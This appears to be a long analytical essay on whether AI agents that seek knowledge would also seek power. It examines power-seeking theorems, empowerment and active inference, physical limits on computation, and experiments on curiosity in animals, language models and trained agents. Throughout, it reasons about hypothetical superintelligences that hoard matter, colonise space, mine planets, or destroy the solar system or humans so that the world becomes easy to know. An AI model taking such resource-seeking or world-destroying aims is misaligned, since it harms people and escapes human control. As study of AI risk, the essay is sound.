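The mathematician doesn't pursue wealth because getting rich would take time away from mathematics. A superintelligence might be able to build machines that acquired resources for it while it worked on theorems, so it would have much less to give up. This fits Tarsney's finding that we can predict power-seeking more confidently when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

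### Do the theorems cover agents that want knowledge?

The theorems don't clearly apply to an agent with the mathematician's goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that knows the state of every region and the effect of every action. Such an agent has nothing to learn about the world, so if it wanted only to gain information, every strategy would be equally good. Extra resources couldn't help it, and the theorem about all its best strategies would not apply. They acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient, and they leave incentives to acquire computing power or discover truths that are hard to compute for future work.

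The model does cover an agent that wants records of knowledge, such as discs full of proofs, because the discs are part of a region's state. But like the pi calculator, this agent treats knowledge as a product. It adds up the utilities of the regions, so two copies of the same encyclopaedia in different regions are worth twice as much to it as one.

Turner's model attaches rewards to states, but what an information-seeker gains from visiting a place depends on what it already knows. A second visit to a museum is usually worth less than the first. We could include the agent's beliefs in the definition of a state, but the theorem would then concern most ways of assigning rewards to combinations of places and beliefs, and very few of these would reward learning.

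An epistemic goal could easily be an exception to what holds for most goals. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't come back through either. One leads to a garden with a thousand paths that the agent already knows perfectly, and the other leads to a cell containing one unread letter. The garden offers far more options, but an agent that seeks information would choose the cell.

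A knowledge-seeker might still want a great deal of power for the informal reasons that Omohundro and Bostrom gave, but neither theorem does much to strengthen those reasons in its case.

### From curiosity to power

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, try to derive power-seeking directly from curiosity. They argue that an agent can seek power even when power brings no reward, because it wants to reduce its uncertainty and keep its options open. They say this is true even of an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity. If they are right, wanting knowledge and wanting power differ much less than the grid example suggests.

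Hayashi and Takahashi start from Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues described in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do now, whereas AIXI searches through every possible plan. Let π* be the best policy and ζ the agent's prediction of its own behaviour. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty proportional to D(π*, ζ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The penalty is zero if the prediction matches the best policy and positive otherwise.

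They then bring in variational empowerment, an approximation that is easier to calculate. It relies on a guess about which actions led to a given outcome, and a poor guess makes the agent's empowerment look lower than it is. Hayashi and Takahashi identify the guess with ζ and the correct answer with π*. Leaving out the sum over time steps, they get

variational empowerment = empowerment − D(π*, ζ).

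As the agent learns, ζ approaches π* and the penalty falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment then reaches its maximum, and that AIXI therefore maximises empowerment.

This doesn't follow, because a penalty of zero means only that variational empowerment equals empowerment, which could be high or low. Suppose the grid's only reward is in the corner. An agent starts in the open with a penalty of 0.4 bits, so its variational empowerment over one step is 2.32 − 0.4 = 1.92 bits. It then learns the best policy, walks to the corner and stays there. The penalty is now zero, but the agent's variational empowerment has fallen to 1.58 bits. Similarly, an agent chained to a wall could predict its own behaviour perfectly and have no control over anything.

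The derivation has other gaps. Empowerment depends on everything the agent could do, but Hayashi and Takahashi replace this free choice of actions with the best policy. Salge and colleagues warn that the two differ. An agent whose best policy is always to stay in the corner never varies its actions, so the actions it takes carry no information.

Hayashi and Takahashi also use the agent's history as the outcome, and they define it to include the agent's past actions. Taken literally, this means every action leads to a different outcome, even when two actions have the same effect on the world. The agent's empowerment would then be 2.32 bits in the corner too, because its history would show whether it had walked into a wall or stood still. Salge and colleagues also describe this problem and point out that it makes empowerment the same everywhere.

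The earlier proof about Self-AIXI shows that the value of its policy approaches the best possible value. It doesn't guarantee that the agent's behaviour approaches one particular best policy, since two different policies can be equally good.

### Whether empowerment is curiosity

Even if the derivation worked, it would be about empowerment, which Hayashi and Takahashi mistakenly treat as a form of curiosity. The agent with a complete map has no information to gain, but it still has more empowerment in some places than in others. Conversely, an astronomer can learn a great deal from watching an eclipse, although she has no control over it. Salge and colleagues say that empowerment isn't designed to make an agent explore. An agent with high empowerment can be satisfied without learning more about its surroundings, even if it knows little about them.

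Hayashi and Takahashi have a reason for connecting the two, since an agent that doesn't know what its actions do has to try them to find out where it has the most control. An empowerment bonus can therefore encourage exploration. But this exploration is a means to control, and it stops once the agent can learn nothing more that would increase its control.

They illustrate their claim with a choice between two regions that offer the same immediate reward. In one, the agent has many possible actions and partial knowledge, while in the other it has fewer actions and less information. Because the regions differ in both respects, the example can't show whether the agent values actions or information. A better test is a choice between a workshop full of familiar tools and an unexplored observatory whose telescope can't be moved. An empowerment-seeker would choose the workshop, and a curious agent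 would choose the observatory.

An AI scientist might still seek power, as Hayashi and Takahashi fear, but only as a means to knowledge. They were trying to go beyond explanations of this kind, in which an agent seeks power only as a means to another goal.

### Knowledge and preference in active inference

Hayashi and Takahashi also appeal to active inference, a theory of behaviour associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It describes agents as minimising "free energy", which is roughly a measure of how badly an agent's model fits what it observes. In the usual version, the value of a plan has two parts:

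value = expected information gain + expected log-probability of the observations under the agent's preferences.

The information gain is the plan's epistemic value, and the other part is its pragmatic value. The theory represents preferences as probabilities, so an agent that likes being warm assigns a high probability to feeling warm.

Suppose the agent gives warmth a probability of 0.8 and cold 0.2, and has no other preferences. Staying by the stove teaches it nothing and has a pragmatic value of log₂ 0.8, or −0.32. Going outside to read a sign has a pragmatic value of log₂ 0.2, or −2.32, plus the information it gains. If the sign settles a question with two equally likely answers, the agent gains 1 bit, for a total of −1.32, so it stays by the stove. If there are eight equally likely answers, it gains 3 bits, for a total of 0.68, so it goes out.

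The epistemic part is the same kind of quantity that Orseau's information-seeker maximises. Neither part is empowerment. An agent that knows the whole grid and has no preference among the squares gets the same value from every move, so it has no reason to go to the centre. An agent of this kind would seek control only if control helped it learn something or get observations it preferred, or if a designer made control one of its preferences.

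Hayashi and Takahashi derive empowerment from a different part of the free-energy formula, "under suitable rearrangements or sign conventions". The sign determines whether the agent benefits from actions whose effects it can tell apart or is worse off for them.

They also argue that AIXI is already curious, because choosing the action with the highest expected reward is equivalent to minimising expected free energy. They show this by converting expected rewards into probabilities, so that the best action becomes the most probable one. But we could do the same for Omohundro's chess robot without changing its goal. It would still investigate something only if that helped it win, whereas the agent by the stove would go out into the cold for 3 bits it could never use.

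## Where the two aims lead to different actions

Suppose an agent reaches a planet that nobody has studied. If it mines the planet at once, it gets 10 units of material but destroys 6 bits of information. If it studies the planet first, it gets the 6 bits, but the delay leaves it with only 9 units. Counting only these gains, an agent that wants only knowledge would study, and an agent that wants only resources would mine. Either could do the opposite for the sake of later gains, because material helps an agent to learn and knowledge helps it to get material.

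Suppose an agent can either mine at once and get 10 units of material, or study first and get 6 bits of knowledge and 9 units. If each unit will later let it learn k bits elsewhere, a knowledge-maximiser values mining at once at 10k bits and studying first at 6 + 9k bits, so it mines at once only if k exceeds 6. If each bit will later earn r units, a resource-maximiser values mining at once at 10 units and studying first at 9 + 6r units, so it studies first only if r exceeds 1/6.

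| | r below 1/6 | r above 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| **k below 6** | The knowledge-maximiser studies and the resource-maximiser mines | Both study |
| **k above 6** | Both mine | The knowledge-maximiser mines and the resource-maximiser studies |

The strange case at the bottom right disappears if the knowledge-maximiser looks one step further ahead. The 6 bits would let it gain 6r units, which would yield another 6rk bits, so it should mine at once only if k × (1 − 6r) exceeds 6. That can't happen if r is above 1/6, and if r is 0.1, k must be above 15. So if both agents plan well, they disagree only when the knowledge-maximiser studies a planet that the resource-maximiser would mine.

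We should expect this disagreement mostly late in an agent's career, because knowledge is less useful as a tool when fewer planets are left to mine. So r probably starts high, which would lead both agents to study, and then falls towards zero. Changes in k are harder to predict, but physics limits how high k can go.

### How much knowledge a kilogram can buy

An agent can in principle calculate without using up energy, but it can't erase information for free. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit takes at least

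E = k_B × T × ln 2

joules, where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvins and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, this is 2.9 × 10^−23 joules. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains that the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it goes into another bit, the computer has only moved it. If it goes into the random motion of molecules, it increases their entropy.

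Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing. The computer draws energy from a battery and returns it afterwards. But a real computer makes errors, and correcting them requires erasing bits. A learner also needs blank memory for each new observation, so once its memory is full, it must erase something or find matter to build more memory.

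Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second on about 2 × 10^31 bits, but it would be a plasma at nearly a billion degrees. Even if it made only one error in 10 billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the Sun's total output. A kilogram of ordinary matter that stored one bit in each atom would hold about 10^25 bits and could perform about 10^40 operations a second.

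If an agent turned a kilogram of matter entirely into energy, it could erase about 3 × 10^39 bits at 3 K. The same kilogram used as memory holds only 10^25 bits. So an agent that wants to keep what it learns would probably run short of memory long before energy.

A knowledge-maximiser can't know everything. Suppose it has two equally complicated planets and no other matter. Recording every atom of one planet would take at least a planet's worth of memory, so it would have to turn the other planet into memory and lose whatever there was to learn there. Regular structures take less memory, since a perfect crystal can be described by its size and repeating pattern, but most planets aren't that regular. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits, leaving aside any bits that gravity might store. A computer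 would need at least that many operations and bits to simulate the universe exactly. No agent inside the universe could run such a simulation, so a knowledge-maximiser has to decide which details to leave out.

### Seeing further than it can reach

The two agents also care about different regions of space. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that nothing we do now can affect anything more than 16.5 billion light-years away, because the accelerating expansion of space carries more distant galaxies away too quickly. But we can observe regions up to 46.4 billion light-years away. The ratio of the two volumes is (16.5/46.4)³, so we can affect less than 5% of the galaxies we can see. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that the observable universe contains about 6 × 10^22 stars, and that our radio signals will pass only about 2 × 10^21 of them.

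A knowledge-maximiser would have reason to build telescopes to study the other 95% of galaxies, while a resource-maximiser would have little use for them except as evidence about physics that might help it elsewhere.

Both agents have reason to hurry. Every galaxy outside our Local Group will eventually move beyond our reach, and Ord calculates that we will lose the nearest neighbouring groups in about 150 billion years. Krauss and Starkman argue in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that our ability to gather information about the large-scale structure of the universe will also start to decline permanently, and soon on a cosmic timescale. *A Map of the Universe* finds that the number of galaxies we can ever see is 2.36 times the number visible today, but we would see the new ones only as they were long ago, and their light would keep getting fainter and redder. Ord warns that the standard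 model of cosmology isn't settled, and that these limits may not hold if the expansion doesn't keep accelerating.

### Whether to wait for a colder universe

An agent might be able to postpone thinking even if it can't postpone observing. Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) therefore argues that an agent that wants to compute as much as possible should gather resources early and then lie dormant, or "aestivate". In about 1.4 trillion years, the background temperature will have fallen from 3 K to its minimum of about 2.7 × 10^−30 K, so each joule will allow about 10^30 times as many erasures. The mass of the Earth, turned into energy, would then power more computation than the entire observable universe would today.

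The minimum temperature also gives the agent a reason to start computing eventually. If the universe kept cooling forever, the agent could always do better by waiting longer, like Wyeth and Hutter's agent that never presses its button. Sandberg and colleagues think it might be sensible to start much earlier, in about 270 billion years, because below 10^−8 K quantum effects limit error correction more than heat does. The agent should also compute slowly, because when its own waste heat sets its temperature, spreading the same energy over 16 times as long doubles the number of erasures it can perform.

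Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that this wrongly assumes the agent has to release its entropy into the background radiation. The universe is full of things that are not yet in equilibrium and can absorb entropy instead. Suppose the agent has a hot tank and a cold tank. Heat flowing from the hot tank to the cold one can drive an engine that erases bits and puts their entropy into the cold tank, until both tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits the agent can erase depends on how far from equilibrium the tanks were at the start, not on how cold the sky is, so the agent gains nothing by waiting.

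Waiting helps only after the agent controls all the matter it can reach and has brought all of it to a single temperature. Bennett and colleagues show that the number of erasures it can then get from the matter is proportional to

x − 1 − ln x,

where x is the temperature of the matter divided by that of the background. If the agent acts when the matter is twice as hot as the background, this is 0.31. If it waits until the matter is 100 times as hot, it is 94.4, about 300 times as much.

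Even then, instead of waiting, the agent can enclose some of the background radiation in an insulated box, let the radiation outside cool, and use the temperature difference. It needs matter to build the boxes, so the cooling of the universe gives it an extra reason to take matter that would otherwise be useless. Bennett and colleagues admit that a more realistic model of the far future might change the result, but their objection seems decisive against waiting now.

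The dispute makes little difference to an agent's early conduct, because on both views it should acquire matter first, and they disagree only about when to use it. Bennett and colleagues say the argument applies equally to an agent that wants to arrange galaxies as works of art rather than to think. The two aims lead to different actions once the agent has its energy. A knowledge-maximiser has to use some of it to learn anything, whereas an agent that wants to hold as much usable energy as possible is set back by every experiment that uses more energy than it helps the agent gain.

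Sandberg and colleagues also suggest that an advanced civilisation would lose little by sleeping, because it would mostly have "seen it all". This is plausible if the civilisation wants information only as a tool. But an agent that values every bit equally would miss a great deal, because stars would burn out while it slept. It would do best to observe now, store the results, and put off only the thinking that can wait.

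### When the agent would stop

Bostrom argued that even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to colonise much of the universe. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds a limit to this. A probe launched today at speed v, as a fraction of the speed of light, can eventually reach distant galaxies from which no signal could ever get home. The fraction of the colonised volume from which n one-way messages could still pass in turn between a new colony and home is

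1/(1 + v × n)³.

Probes that travel at almost the speed of light can send even one message home from only 1/8 of the volume they can reach, and they can send a report and get an answer in only 1/27 of it.

How far an agent would expand therefore depends on exactly what it wants. An agent that wants its copies to control matter would colonise the whole volume. An agent that wants to know things at home would stop at the inner eighth of the volume, since it would receive nothing from probes sent further. An agent that wants to respond to what its colonies report would stop at the inner 1/27.

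The home-based knowledge-maximiser would have no other reason to go further. Krauss and Starkman calculate in *Universal Limits on Computation* that energy from beyond the same inner eighth could never reach it either, and that it could collect at most 1/64 of the energy now within its horizon. It also wouldn't need to occupy the outer region for defence, because anything that set out from there after the maximiser's probes arrived could never reach its home.

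This limit on expansion doesn't limit how long the knowledge-seeking agent keeps learning, even if its prior has finite entropy and its gains keep shrinking. By contrast, an agent that only wants to hold matter eventually has nothing to do except guard it.

### What the agent would preserve

A knowledge-maximiser has reason to protect whatever it hasn't studied. Once it has recorded the planet's 6 bits, the planet is worth only its 9 units of material, unless the planet keeps producing new information. If k is 2, the agent could use that material to gain 18 bits elsewhere, so it would mine a dead planet it had finished studying. It would leave a living planet that yields half a bit a year intact if it could go on studying it for over 36 years. The agent would therefore preserve living things for longer than rocks, but only while it could learn more from them than it could by using their atoms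 elsewhere.

An agent that hoards matter has no reason to care how that matter is arranged. Burning a library would leave it with practically the same mass, as long as no smoke escaped. An agent that hoards usable energy would prefer to keep the books unburnt, but only because they are fuel.

The two aims can lead to different choices even about a storage disc. Erasing a disc full of random-looking data takes energy, while a blank disc can absorb entropy from elsewhere, which makes it a small store of usable energy. A power-maximiser would therefore prefer the disc blank, while a knowledge-maximiser would prefer it full of new observations. At 3 K, the difference for a disc of 10^25 bits is only about 290 joules, enough to lift a child by a metre. The conflict matters much more for planets, where a few bits might require a whole unit of material.

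Different kinds of hoarder would also preserve different things. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star loses only about 0.07% of its mass as light over its lifetime, so hoarders would save little matter by putting out the stars. Black holes matter more to a hoarder of ordinary matter, because they permanently lock up about 2.5% of the matter that goes into forming stars. An agent that wants its matter in one place could send machines to distant regions to push matter home before the expansion of the universe carries it away, but even if the machines travelled at the speed of light, moving the matter would use up all but 7.7% of the reachable mass. An agent that counted distant matter as its own would leave it where it was.

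### Whether the agent would share

Two knowledge-maximisers can both gain by sharing. Suppose each has enough material to learn 18 bits. If they study different things and exchange the results, each ends up with 36 bits, minus whatever they give up to make the copies. Copying 10^25 bits at 3 K onto memory they first had to clear would take the same 290 joules as before. Two matter-hoarders with 9 tonnes each still have 18 tonnes between them after any exchange. They might gain by trading matter for help with mining, but no tonne can belong to both.

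An agent that wants knowledge won't necessarily share it with everyone. If it tells an agent that hoards matter where to find an unstudied asteroid rich in iron, the hoarder may melt the asteroid down before anyone can study it. The knowledge-seeking agent could safely publish a theorem about prime numbers but might keep its best maps and weapons designs secret. An agent whose goal is to know things that nobody else knows would have a reason not to share at all, since that goal is as competitive as owning land.

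Distance also limits how much knowledge can be shared. Olson calculates that we could exchange about 2,770 successive messages with colonies in NGC 300, a galaxy 6 million light-years away, before the expansion of space cut us off. With the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, 230 million light-years away, we could exchange only about 70. Sandberg and colleagues point out that if knowledge has value only when a whole civilisation shares it, there is much less reason to expand far beyond a supercluster. Copies that hoard matter don't need to stay in touch, as long as they keep the same goal.

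### Questions that no computation can settle

Some questions would stay open even for an agent with unlimited energy. In a paper published in 1937, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Suppose there were such a program, H. We could then write a program D that applies H to D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop and stops if H predicts that D will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

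An agent can learn that a program stops by running it until it stops. If the program never stops, the agent may be able to prove this, but no method will find a proof in every case, and the agent cannot always tell in advance which cases are hopeless. An agent that wants the answer to one such question might therefore keep acquiring computers forever, as Minsky's machine might if the Riemann hypothesis had no proof. An agent that wants as many answers as possible would do better to run many programs in turn and spend less time on those that had already run for a long time. An agent that hoards matter would ignore the question unless the answer would help it get more matter.

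Many questions that a computer could answer in principle are also out of reach. Krauss and Starkman calculate that any one observer can process at most 1.35 × 10^120 bits in the future of the universe. Trying every setting of 400 on-off switches would take 2^400 steps, or about 2.6 × 10^120, which exceeds that limit if each step processes one bit. The limit applies to computing that uses up energy for every bit, but in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, they allow that nearly reversible computing might, on certain assumptions, permit endless calculation with finite energy.

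More computing wouldn't help answer questions about places we can't observe. According to *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, most of the matter in the universe lies beyond our horizon unless the universe is small enough for us to see all of it, so observation can't settle its overall shape. An agent that wants to learn would work on something else, because it expects no information from these questions. An agent that wants to be certain of everything can never fully succeed, because it could only suspend judgement about what lies beyond the horizon. But it might find an easier way to be certain about what lies within its reach.

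### Being right and finding out

In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander imagines developers who reward an AI whenever it seems curious. The AI uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to Neptune's moons. But its learned goal is to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system, with more weight given to whatever interests humans. Once it is powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it can be completely confident that it knows every fact about an empty one.

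Suppose there are 100 equally important facts about a solar system and an agent knows 60 of them. If it wants to know as large a share of the facts as possible, it could learn 30 more and reach 90%. But if it destroyed everything the other 40 facts were about, only the 60 it already knows would remain, and it would reach 100%. An agent that wants to learn as many facts as possible would gain 30 by studying, but would gain none by destroying things and would lose the chance to learn the other 40.

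Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker could predict perfectly by showing itself a blank screen. Alexander's AI instead makes the world itself easy to predict, so preventing an agent from tampering with its senses would not be enough. Treanor proposes measuring how closely an agent's picture resembles the world, but an agent could score well on this measure by emptying the world, since an empty world is very easy to picture accurately.

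Designers could partly fix this by tying the goal to a date. If the agent wanted to know what the solar system was like on 1 January 2030, destroying things after that date would only destroy evidence. But once it had recorded everything it could, the goal would give it no reason to keep the originals.

Alexander also imagines an AI whose curiosity depends on a mathematical measure of complexity. It replaces humans with random noise because noise scores higher on that measure. A surprise-seeker makes the same mistake when it prefers the four-sided die to the test, but an information-seeker would not.

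An agent that wants to learn has reason to keep the world varied, at least until it has studied it. Suppose it has eight unexplored moons, each equally likely to have any of four kinds of interior. It can learn 2 bits from each moon, or 16 in total. If it melted them all into identical iron spheres before looking inside, it would have nothing left to learn from them. An agent that hoards matter might prefer the spheres because they are easier to store, and one that wants only to be right might prefer them because they are easier to describe. The learner couldn't replace the lost variety by designing new moons, because it would already know what it had put in them. It would have to leave some of the world unplanned.

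## Experiments on agents that seek information or control

An agent that wants knowledge only as a tool has no reason to give anything up for a fact that can't change its choices. We can test for this by offering a subject information that describes its coming reward but can't increase it, then seeing whether the subject takes the information and how much it will sacrifice to get it. Psychologists have run tests like this on animals for almost 75 years.

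### Animals that pay for useless news

In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) trained two macaque monkeys to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one. A few seconds later, the monkey got either a big drink of water or a tiny one, with equal probability whichever target it had chosen. One colour brought up a shape that showed which drink was coming, while the other brought up a shape picked at random. One monkey chose the informative colour about 80% of the time and the other almost always, though a monkey that cared only about water would have had no reason to prefer either colour.

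The monkeys might have preferred early information because they enjoyed the water more when they could get their mouths ready for it. To test this, the researchers added a later signal that always revealed the size of the drink in time for the monkeys to prepare. The monkeys still preferred to find out at once rather than slightly later. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched too, so they weren't just fond of one colour.

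The researchers also recorded 47 brain cells, probably dopamine neurons, that responded to the prospect of water. The same cells responded to the prospect of information, and more strongly in the monkey with the stronger preference for it. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka suggest that an animal that learns from predictions needs advance signals to learn well, so its brain treats them as a reward. If so, advance information is another useful means that has become something like an end. The same may not happen in machines. The researchers note that TD(λ), a popular algorithm for learning from rewards, makes an agent averse to advance information.

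Subjects in this experiment gave up nothing to get the information, so even a very slight preference for it could have produced these results. In *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) found that monkeys would choose information even when they had to give up some of their water to get it.

Starlings will give up far more to learn early whether food is coming. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, offered six birds two options, each followed by a 10-second wait. The informative option led to food 20% of the time and showed the bird immediately whether food was coming. The other led to food 50% of the time but gave no sign of the outcome during the wait. By the end of training, the birds chose the informative option 99.9% of the time. They kept doing so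 when the researchers cut its chance of food to 10%, which meant losing 80% of the food they could have had. At 5%, choices varied a lot from bird to bird, and at zero the birds switched to the other option.

The birds understood the signals. When they could choose between the signals directly, they at least 82% of the time chose the one for certain food over one for a 50% chance of food, and they hardly ever chose the one for no food.

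Vasconcelos and colleagues think the birds were following a rule that works in the wild, where a predator can abandon a chase as soon as it sees that the prey will escape. Suppose each chase takes 10 seconds, and a bird meets ten insects of a kind that it catches 10% of the time. If it can tell at once which one it will catch, it chases only that one and gets one insect in 10 seconds. With ten insects of a kind that it catches half the time but can't judge in advance, it chases all ten and gets five in 100 seconds, or one every 20 seconds. The informative kind therefore yields twice as many insects per second of chasing.

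This calculation leaves out the time the bird spends searching, which the researchers assume starlings ignore when they choose between options. If we include search time, the informative kind is better only when the bird needs less than 1.25 seconds, on average, to find each insect. So at these odds the rule would often be bad in the wild too.

The foraging explanation also raises a doubt about whether the starlings valued information at all. They may not have counted the time they spent waiting for food they knew wasn't coming. That would fit another of the researchers' findings, that the birds stopped preferring the informative option when its signal came only just before the outcome.

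### Curiosity or good news?

Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, review a different explanation, in which the animal wants the signal for food because it associates that signal with food, and mostly ignores the signal for no food. Under this explanation, the animal has no interest in the information itself.

The two explanations predict different responses to bad news. A curious animal should want bad news, because a signal that means "no food" removes as much uncertainty as one that means "food". Pigeons don't seem to want information when the only clear signal is a bad one. Rats still prefer the informative option when experimenters remove the signal for food, so the rats must infer good news from the absence of bad news. Goldfish show no preference for advance information, even though they can learn by association. Ajuwon and colleagues say that the two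 mechanisms may operate together in rats and monkeys, and that how far these experiments measure curiosity is still an open question.

Humans aren't the only animals that give up rewards for information they can't use, though this doesn't tell us how likely an artificial mind is to do the same. The amount they give up varies a lot between species. According to *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*, pigeons and starlings accept 80% less food, while rats have given up at least 20%.

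If a superintelligence took the same test, its choice would be easier to interpret in one way, because it would understand that the information was useless and wouldn't be applying a rule meant for chasing insects. But it might care a great deal about physics even if it had no interest in the size of its next reward. A fair test would have to offer it several kinds of useless fact and convince it that none would ever be useful.

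### Language models that consult an expert at a loss

Nobody seems to have run exactly this test on a language model. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published experiment. Seven models were given 2,291 multiple-choice questions and could either answer or consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point from either source, but a model lost points for consulting the expert. With the largest deduction, 1.5 points for the wait, consulting the expert left a model with at most −0.5 points, while a wrong answer of its own left it with 0. All seven models still consulted the expert, at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%.

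You et al. describe this as a failure to choose well rather than a desire to know the right answer above all else, and their other results support them. A model with that desire would ask more often when the expert was better. When help was free and the researchers raised the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95%, a model that maximised its score would have asked 42 to 72 percentage points more often. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6, and four of the models asked slightly less.

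The models also reacted to details that should have had no effect or the opposite effect. Introducing a 0.1-point penalty for asking made four models ask more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points. In a version with no penalty, five models asked more often when the prompt mentioned that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, in one case by 23 percentage points.

All seven agents could compare numbers, picking the larger of two at least 98.5% of the time. But when they had to work out from the accuracies and the cost whether to ask, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69% of the time. When the researchers wrote out both expected scores, they chose it 83.4% to 99.7% of the time.

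These seven models are fairly small and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. But You and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the experiment on 46 models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. At the highest price, 16 of them clearly asked for help more than half the time. Further training on the task recovered 59% to 87% of the points that three of the small models had been losing through bad choices. That is what we'd expect if the bad choices came from habit, although training can also change a model's goals.

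Even if the models had chosen more sensibly, this design couldn't isolate a desire for knowledge, because the expert's answer replaces the model's own. An agent might give up points for it because it wants to answer correctly, without caring whether it learns anything. In a better version, the model would give a final answer before the experimenter offered to reveal the correct one for a point. On other trials, the experimenter would offer random letters for a point instead. If a model chose the answers but not the letters, and chose the answers less often as they required more points, confusion would be a much less plausible explanation.

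Other experiments involve useful information, so we can't use them to answer our question. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), for example, language models choose between baskets of prizes and can pay to see what the baskets contain.

Language-model agents don't always use relevant information even when they have it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted solutions where the agents would find them. The agents regularly found the solutions and then ignored them. With more room to reason and better prompts, they used the solutions more often but still ignored some, and training on a narrow set of similar tasks made them less likely to use what they found. The settings that made the agents most responsive to surprises also gave the best results on the original tasks. That fits Gwern's view that training produces curiosity where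 curiosity is rewarded, and suggests that these agents' training didn't reward it enough.

The questions a model asks in conversation are even weaker evidence that it wants information. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) distinguishes curious questions from the other questions that language models ask people, and finds that reflective and exploratory ones can encourage people to stay curious. But a model gives up nothing by asking a question and may please the user, so it could ask excellent questions without wanting the answers. We also can't assume that a model's interests resemble ours. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) finds that models and people differ in how they decide what to learn.

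### Agents trained on curiosity alone

When researchers train an agent from scratch, they know what its reward was. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents whose only reward was their own error in predicting what would happen next. A simulated robot learned something like juggling, and two agents playing the video game Pong against each other learned to keep up long rallies, although neither was rewarded for winning. Rallies probably earned both agents more reward because each exchange created a new situation, while a lost point sent the ball back to a familiar start.

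The same reward can also distract an agent. The researchers put a television in a maze, gave the agent a button that changed the channel at random, and offered a separate reward for finding the goal. The television drastically slowed learning, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal reliably.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose that an agent's prediction error in a new room starts at 10 and falls by 1 on each visit until it reaches 0. The room yields a total reward of 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. If the error in front of the television stays at 10, the television yields 60 in the first six steps and another 10 at every step after that.

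The mathematical models predict that a surprise-seeker will prefer dice to tests, and this result shows the same preference in a real program. Burda and colleagues point out that things that aren't truly random can trap an agent in the same way, if it is too limited to predict them or can't observe enough of them to do so. A superintelligence would be trapped less often, since it could predict far more. But it would still meet things that no feasible computation could predict, such as the output of a good cipher, and a reward for prediction errors would make those as attractive as static.

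*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem back to 1991, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the agent for reducing its errors instead of for making them. In the example above, the room would then yield 10 in total and the television nothing. Later researchers tried several other solutions:

- An agent can ignore whatever has nothing to do with its own actions. This works until the agent gets a remote control, because the noise then does depend on what it does.
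- An agent can count how often it has been in each situation and seek out the rare ones. This has worked in small grid worlds, but in a richer world almost every situation is unique, so the counts tell the agent very little.
- An agent can estimate how much of its error is unavoidable noise and disregard that part. This is the solution that the 2021 paper itself develops.

The last of these is close to what the information-seeker KL-KSA does when it values an action at its expected surprise minus the part that is noise. But a real agent has to estimate how much of the surprise is noise, and it can mistake something it doesn't yet understand for noise.

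*Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) instead changes what the agent perceives. It trains the agent to represent successive images as similarly as possible. Random pictures on a television then all look like their average, which is easy to predict, so the agent loses interest in them. This seems to carry a risk, since the agent could also blur together rapid changes that matter.

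These experiments show that rewarding an agent only for gaining information can produce skilled behaviour, and that small changes to the definition of that reward determine whether the agent explores the maze or watches television. But like any experiment with an exploration bonus, they don't show what final goal the agent would end up with.

### Knowledge-seekers in a small world

*AIXIjs* is a program that runs workable versions of AIXI and its relatives, including the surprise-seeking and information-seeking agents, so that people can watch them in the same simple environments. As far as its author knew in 2017, it provided the first experimental comparison of these agents in non-trivial environments.

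Suppose a prize is hidden under one of the 100 squares in a grid. An information-seeker that knows this, but not where the prize is, has log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits to gain. It searches the grid as thoroughly as an agent that wants the prize would. Once they find it, the prize-seeker stays there to collect it, while the information-seeker has nothing left to do.

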